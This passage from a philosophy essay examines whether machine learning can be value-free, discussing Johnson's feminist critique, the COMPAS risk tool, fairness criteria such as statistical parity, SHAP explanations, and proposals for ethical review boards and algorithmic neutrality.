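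Johnson finds support for this division of labour in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes five steps: assess, interpret, plan, implement and evaluate. COMPAS belongs to the first step, and people carry out the rest. Jeffrey was less confident than philosophers usually suggest. Sterkenburg points out that Jeffrey saw "great difficulties" in the view that scientists only assign probabilities.

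Rudner anticipated this move. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability is also accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value, and this could be wrong too. Hicks and colleagues add that analysts have to decide how precise to be. Telling a judge "30%" is more useful than saying "between 5% and 60%", but it is also more likely to be wrong.

Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act. Someone who half expects rain hasn't decided anything, so there is no decision for ethics to guide. Daniel Steel objects that this describes an ideal reasoner. Real scientists often have no definite degree of belief, and the degrees they do have may break the rules of probability. A scientist who reports "30%" has therefore settled on a number, which is much like accepting a hypothesis. Johnson notes that this objection may be weaker for machines,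 since a program can follow the rules of probability more closely than a person can. Machine learning may therefore fit the value-free ideal better than human science does in this respect.

But people still have to build the program. Steel notes that any complex statistical analysis involves choosing among types of probability distribution, and Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg argue that early modelling decisions compound and affect the final probabilities. Suppose a tool's records contain five people with some rare profile, none of whom reoffended. The raw frequency is 0%, which is hard to trust with so few cases. One standard correction adds an imaginary reoffender and an imaginary non-reoffender, which gives 1/7, or about 14%. Another adds half of each and gives 1/12, or about 8%. If a court acts on scores of 10% or higher, the choice of correction determines whether it acts on the next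 person with that profile.

Brian MacGillivray, who defends value-free risk assessment, recommends formal methods for such uncertainty, including using several models. Hicks and colleagues reply that analysts must still choose which models to include and how many. They conclude that an analyst who makes such a trade-off is appealing to some set of values, "or at least aligning themselves with" it. That qualification is a large concession. If an engineer picks a correction out of habit, her choice may help one group and harm another, but social values are then an effect of the choice, not a reason for it. Douglas's standard gives a better argument. An engineer who can foresee that her choice will put more people in jail would be negligent to ignore this, so the consequences are a reason she ought to consider, whether or not she does.

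MacGillivray also asks what authority scientists have to weigh consequences on everyone else's behalf. Hicks and colleagues answer that scientists can use values that the public or its representatives have endorsed. This is plausible for a threshold, which a legislature could set, but a legislature seems less likely to have a view on whether to add half an imaginary defendant or a whole one to the data.

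### What judges do with a score

Johnson grants for the sake of argument that assigning probabilities could be value-free, but she replies that most machine learning programs also classify things and act on the classification, as when the car brakes or the lights come on. COMPAS does more than report a probability too, because someone had to decide that a score of 4 is "low" and a 5 is "medium". When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending, black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly classed as future reoffenders, compared with about twice as likely when "medium" scores counted too.

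She also argues that a score has authority, so even a mere estimate can change what judges do. Her main evidence is an experiment by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020). They randomly assigned 340 judges to read one of four versions of a drug case and pass sentence. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and the file either included risk assessment information or left it out. A summary of the study, Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison:

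| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The researchers suspect that judges had treated poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, and that the risk information led them to see it as a sign of future crime. The information made judges harsher to the poorer defendant and more lenient to the wealthier one. This supports Johnson's claim that scores influence judges, but it gives less support to her claim that they often increase disparities for marginalised groups. The gap between the defendants changed direction but grew only from 13.7 to 16.8 points, and the experiment varied wealth, not race. The researchers also chose a case that could reasonably go either way, and they expect weaker effects in real courtrooms.

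Some evidence on race comes from a study of actual sentencing, in which the economist Jennifer Doleac and a co-author simulated what would have happened if judges had fully followed an algorithm's advice. Racial disparities might have increased slightly, but the largest change would have been relatively more incarceration of defendants under 23.

A defender of the value-free ideal can say that the judges in Skeem's experiment produced the disparity, not the score. That seems fair for a program that outputs only probabilities. Its designers need not decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, so the threshold argument does not apply to them. But they must still make modelling choices with foreseeable effects, and the demarcation argument, if it works, applies to those choices too.

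The change would not end the dispute about COMPAS either. Suppose the tool in the example above reported accurate probabilities: 60% for everyone it used to flag, 40% for the rest of group A, and 10% for the rest of group B. People who will not reoffend would then get an average score of 48% in group A and 15% in group B, even though no one had set a threshold. The defender can reply that altering the scores to close this gap would make them less accurate. The ideal is then reduced to a rule that the person making the estimate should not adjust a probability to get the decision they want. That rule is worth having, but it offers much less neutrality than people hope for when they hand a decision to a machine.

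## What Johnson recommends, and what adopting feminist virtues would involve

Johnson uses Longino's feminist virtues almost entirely to argue against the distinction between epistemic and social values, and applies one directly to a real system only in a footnote. Although the paper's subtitle, *Feminist Theoretical Virtues in Machine Learning*, suggests a programme for building feminist algorithms, she writes that her goal was not "to advance any distinctively normative claims".

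The virtue of applicability to human needs favours research that improves people's material conditions or relieves their misery. Johnson argues that COMPAS works against this aim because it wrongly marks black defendants as high risk, adding to the harm their community already suffers and continuing a history of injustice. In a footnote, she notes that officials can also use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and that a referee suggested feminist considerations might fit naturally there. The virtue may therefore support this second use of the scores.

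### The rest of Longino's list

Longino's six virtues are empirical adequacy, novelty, ontological heterogeneity, complexity of interaction, applicability to human needs and diffusion of power. Johnson uses novelty and heterogeneity to contrast this list with the traditional one. She doesn't translate the other four virtues into engineering practice, but possible translations are easy to find.

Longino notes that feminist scientists such as Ruth Bleier and Anne Fausto-Sterling used empirical adequacy to discredit research claiming biological causes for sex differences, by exposing faulty designs and bad statistics. An engineer could follow their example by testing a model separately on each group. A speech recogniser that gets 95% of words right overall may get 98% right for men, who supply nine tenths of the test recordings, and only 68% for women.

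A theory has complexity of interaction (Longino later calls it "mutuality") if it treats things as influencing each other, rather than one as active and the other as passive. In Longino's example, older accounts of fertilisation described an energetic sperm acting on a passive egg, and models of mutual interaction revealed how much the egg contributes. In machine learning, an engineer guided by this virtue might ask how a program affects its own data. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police spend 60% of their patrol time in one of them and make 60 of their 100 arrests there. A program trained on those arrests recommends the same patrol split for next year, and the arrests that result from that split seem to confirm the recommendation.

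Longino calls the last two virtues pragmatic, because they matter more for choosing what to work on than for judging whether a theory is plausible. Applicability favours work on hunger, health or the environment, and especially on needs that women have traditionally met. Diffusion of power favours research that people can use and join without arcane expertise or expensive equipment. An engineer who valued diffusion of power might prefer a ten-question checklist that a defendant's lawyer can score by hand, even if a secret formula were slightly more accurate.

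The word "pragmatic" is a problem for Johnson's footnote because the value-free ideal already lets social values guide the choice of projects and the uses of results. Defenders of the ideal could therefore condemn COMPAS for the same reason she does, which makes the one feminist virtue she applies directly among the least useful for refuting the ideal.

Adopting all the feminist virtues would not settle an engineer's choices. A short checklist, for example, diffuses power but leaves out most of the interactions a more complex model could capture. Longino accepts that nobody can fully satisfy all the virtues at once, and that no procedure ranks them. She adds that heterogeneity might not be liberating in a society unlike ours.

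### Feminist epistemology and explanations of models

Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, apply feminist ideas to a particular technique in much more detail. They draw on Donna Haraway, Sandra Harding and Evelyn Fox Keller rather than on Longino's list. They take the idea of *situated knowledge* from Haraway, who holds that people always know things from some social position.

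Hancox-Li and Kumar discuss methods that explain a model by scoring the importance of each input. The developers of one popular method, SHAP, justify it by axioms, including one that requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that such scores mislead when inputs interact. Suppose a lender's model puts the risk of default at 10%, but at 30% for people who are both self-employed and new to borrowing. If the baseline is an applicant who is neither, the Shapley formula behind SHAP splits the extra 20 points equally. A self-employed newcomer would see ten points next to "self-employed" and might expect a salaried job to lower the predicted risk by ten points, when it would actually lower it by twenty.

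They also object to calling such axioms desirable without saying for whom. One user study found that SHAP gave data scientists little help in spotting obvious problems with their data, while another found that its explanations fitted human intuition. Many data scientists trusted SHAP's charts but could not describe what they showed. Hancox-Li and Kumar recommend testing explanations on the people who need them, especially members of marginalised groups, and designing charts that show their own uncertainty.

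An engineer could accept much of this for the sake of accuracy and usefulness alone. The feminist contribution is clearest in the advice about whom to consult. Hancox-Li and Kumar don't reject the axioms for every purpose. Their objection to universal standards matches Johnson's view that no single set of canons suits every problem.

### If neutrality is impossible, should anyone still aim for it?

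Despite her disclaimer, Johnson thinks a few practical conclusions follow from her argument. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If algorithms can't be value-free, then nobody has a duty to make them so.

This refutes a demand for complete neutrality, but people often have good reason to approach a goal they can't reach. Surgeons can't guarantee that a wound will stay free of infection, but they should still wash their hands. As usually stated, the value-free ideal requires scientists to keep social values out only as far as humanly possible, which by definition they can do. Longino herself admits that her conditions for a healthy scientific community, such as equality of intellectual authority, are idealistic, but she values them as grounds for criticising what scientists actually do. A defender of value freedom can value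 that ideal for the same reason.

Johnson would do better to reply that engineers sometimes have no way to get closer to neutrality. Even a 50% threshold for detention, which may look neutral, weighs one kind of error against the other, just as 40% or 60% would. But this reply doesn't cover a developer who skews risk estimates to please a client. That developer can stop, and the value-free ideal gives a good reason to do so.

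### Making the choice openly

Johnson also concludes that engineers may deliberately leave room in a program for an ethical decision. Her example is James Johndrow and Kristian Lum's tool, which makes predictions of reoffending independent of race. They aim for *statistical parity*, meaning that the predictions have the same distribution in each group. If 30% of white defendants get a high score, so do 30% of black defendants. Their method allows a gap between groups up to a chosen limit, which they set at zero.

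They chose parity because nobody has data on who actually commits crimes. Developers have to use substitutes such as rearrest, which reflect bias against black people. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 20 in one group and 30 in the other. A model that predicts rearrest accurately will rate the second group as 50% riskier, although the groups behave alike. Parity removes that error. If the groups did differ, parity could introduce an error instead, and developers can't tell from arrest records alone which situation they are in.

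So the case for parity here is partly a factual judgement about bad data. This fits Sterkenburg's suggestion that people who want to expose the values in machine learning should also pay attention to the epistemic reasons involved. Still, Johndrow and Lum treat the choice as open to challenge and leave its evaluation to "policymakers and ethicists". Someone who believed in value-free algorithms might object on principle to giving ethics a place in the design. If Johnson's argument works, it answers that objection, and developers can make the choice openly. It doesn't show that parity is the right choice.

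Johnson doubts that parity is a good general rule. Women commit fewer crimes than men overall, so equal scores for the sexes would overstate women's risk, as COMPAS already does, or understate men's. She is sceptical of parity even for race, because a wrongly high score may harm a black defendant more than a white one, and because she wants to leave room for preferential treatment that offsets past injustice.

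People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a tool flags 40 of 100 black men, 20 of 100 black women, 20 of 100 white men and 40 of 100 white women. It flags 30% of each race and 30% of each sex, but it flags black men twice as often as white men. Johnson doubts that any simple formula can handle such overlaps. She wants experts in moral philosophy, critical race theory and gender studies to assess each use in its context. But a court needs a rule for thousands of defendants, so someone would eventually have to turn the experts' advice into a number or a decision not to use the tool.

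### An ethical review board

To give such experts a formal role, Johnson proposes an Ethical Review Board for machine learning. She models it on the institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of research. She quotes Heather Douglas, who says these boards came about because individual scientists "were making bad decisions" and the public was angry. Groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute already try to hold developers to account, but Johnson points out that they have no authority to make anyone comply.

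Johnson only sketches the proposal. She doesn't say who would sit on the board, when it would review a program or what it could forbid, though she does cite Seana Shiffrin's concern that research boards can threaten academic freedom. Another difficulty is that a program, unlike a study, may stay in use for years and be put to new uses. One system that learned to classify pastries was later used to identify cancer cells, and approving it for a bakery would have done little to show whether it was suitable for a hospital.

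Even someone who accepts the value-free ideal could support a board that reviewed how organisations use their programs. Johnson's argument implies that the board should also review design choices such as loss functions and thresholds.

### Inheriting or abandoning unjust patterns

Johnson's last practical point comes from the constitutive version of her argument. A program that relies on unjust patterns in society will perpetuate them, but one that abandons them, she says, will fail to predict society as it is. The builder has to choose between the two, and Johnson counts that choice as another value judgement.

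Suppose a company promotes 30% of its men and 10% of its equally able women. A program that predicts promotions well has to give men higher scores. A program that gives everyone a 20% chance of promotion treats the sexes alike, but its prediction is off by ten percentage points for each group.

The company could instead train a program to predict who would do the senior job well. Equal scores for men and women would then be accurate, but only if the measure of good work doesn't come from the same managers. Or it could keep the accurate forecast of promotions and use it to investigate the managers. So a program can reproduce an unjust pattern in its predictions without anyone perpetuating it in their decisions. Johnson is right that somebody has to choose, but the choice doesn't always require sacrificing predictive success, because it includes what to predict and how to use the prediction.

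### Which values are legitimate?

If social values are unavoidable, critics need some way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Holman and Wilholt (2022) call this "the new demarcation problem" and think philosophers should now work on it instead of debating the value-free ideal. In *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, Streppel (2024) uses their work to sort the possible answers for machine learning. The table applies each answer to the threshold in a tool for bail decisions.

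| Strategy | An influence is legitimate if | Example: the bail threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Axiological | the value itself is a good one | Fairness may affect it, but profit may not |
| Consequentialist | it has good results | Any value may affect it if the tool performs well |
| Functionalist | the value plays a proper role | Values may set how much evidence is enough, but may not fix the conclusion in advance |
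| Coordinative | the choice meets other people's expectations | The developer follows a standard that courts rely on |
| Systemic | the surrounding institutions are in order | Outsiders can criticise the threshold and get it changed |

Johnson follows the axiological strategy in her footnote on COMPAS, where she approves of one value and condemns a tool for working against it. Her review board is closer to a systemic answer. Streppel finds that most work on machine learning follows either the axiological or the consequentialist strategy, and that engineers often treat good results as just technical performance. She objects to the axiological strategy because people in a plural society disagree about values and how to rank them.

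Streppel proposes a test for the five existing strategies, *contextual adequacy*, which she adapts from the philosopher Wendy Parker. A good strategy should lead to systems that suit their purpose, which depends on the users, the methods and the background circumstances as well as on accuracy. A medical program may be accurate everywhere and still fail in a region where doctors trust it too much. Streppel also describes a recruitment tool that rates the sentiment of sentences in a CV. It counts "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and an applicant's plain statement of interest in a software job as neutral, so it could be perfectly accurate about sentiment but useless for hiring.

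By this test, *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* rejects the view that any value is fine if performance is good. It also rejects simple statistical definitions of fairness, because equal treatment rates make no sense for a disease that affects one group more. Streppel prefers Ben Green's proposal to reduce both the inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm to people it disadvantages.

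A system can pass the test while serving a bad purpose. Streppel agrees that people should reject some purposes outright, but testing whether a system is adequate for its purpose doesn't identify which ones. Her praise for Green also depends on taking social justice as the purpose, which a critic of his approach might dispute.

### Neutrality relative to an aim

Like Johnson, Phillips-Brown (2024) starts from a system's aim in *Algorithmic neutrality*, but he asks whether values external to that aim play a role in how the system produces its results. If they do, the system is not neutral. A search engine that aims only at relevance would therefore stop being neutral if it ranked false pages lower because they were false, even though truth is an epistemic value that Johnson's opponents would welcome. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page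 denying the Holocaust. The page was relevant to the question, so Phillips-Brown concludes that the fault lay in the aim.

He argues that neutrality in this sense is also impossible for search engines, because relevance has several dimensions. For someone who is just curious about hurricanes, one page might score 9 for being on the topic and 4 for covering popular subjects, while another scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, the second page ranks higher, 7 to 6.5. If topic counts for 70%, the first ranks higher, 7.5 to 6.2. The aim of relevance doesn't determine the weights, so some other value has to determine them.

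Choosing the weights at random doesn't help. A newspaper that picks one candidate at random from a group of two Democrats and four Republicans can give each candidate an equal chance or each party an equal chance, but not both.

Phillips-Brown still leaves room for complaints about bias, because he separates external values that *override* an aim from those that *complement* it. In 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for ranking its own shopping service above rivals that deserved a higher place. Google's financial interest overrode relevance, and the company could have avoided that. Where the aim leaves a choice open, an external value has to complement it, so a critic can object only to the choice of value. For example, a single score for pretrial detention may combine the risk of reoffending with the risk of missing a court date. Someone has to weigh these risks against each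 other, and a defendant can fairly object to the weights. If officials also lowered the scores of defendants with powerful friends, a critic could object that they had overridden the aim.

Johnson can use this distinction to answer anyone who says that complaints of bias are pointless if every algorithm is value-laden. But using it requires knowing the aim, and Phillips-Brown notes that a company's stated aim may differ from its real one. He also says that overriding an aim is bad only to the extent that the aim is worth pursuing.

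So someone has to judge the aims as well. Johnson mostly looks to experts, which is in tension with diffusion of power, the virtue that disfavours reliance on arcane expertise. Hancox-Li and Kumar would include the people the decisions affect, and Johnson's board could include defendants and borrowers as well as philosophers. Longino's conditions for a scientific community also require criticism from all relevant points of view, though she doesn't give every person equal authority on every matter. She accepts that the resulting standards will be local and open to revision. For a bail tool, this could mean a defendant stays in jail because of a threshold that the next county has rejected.
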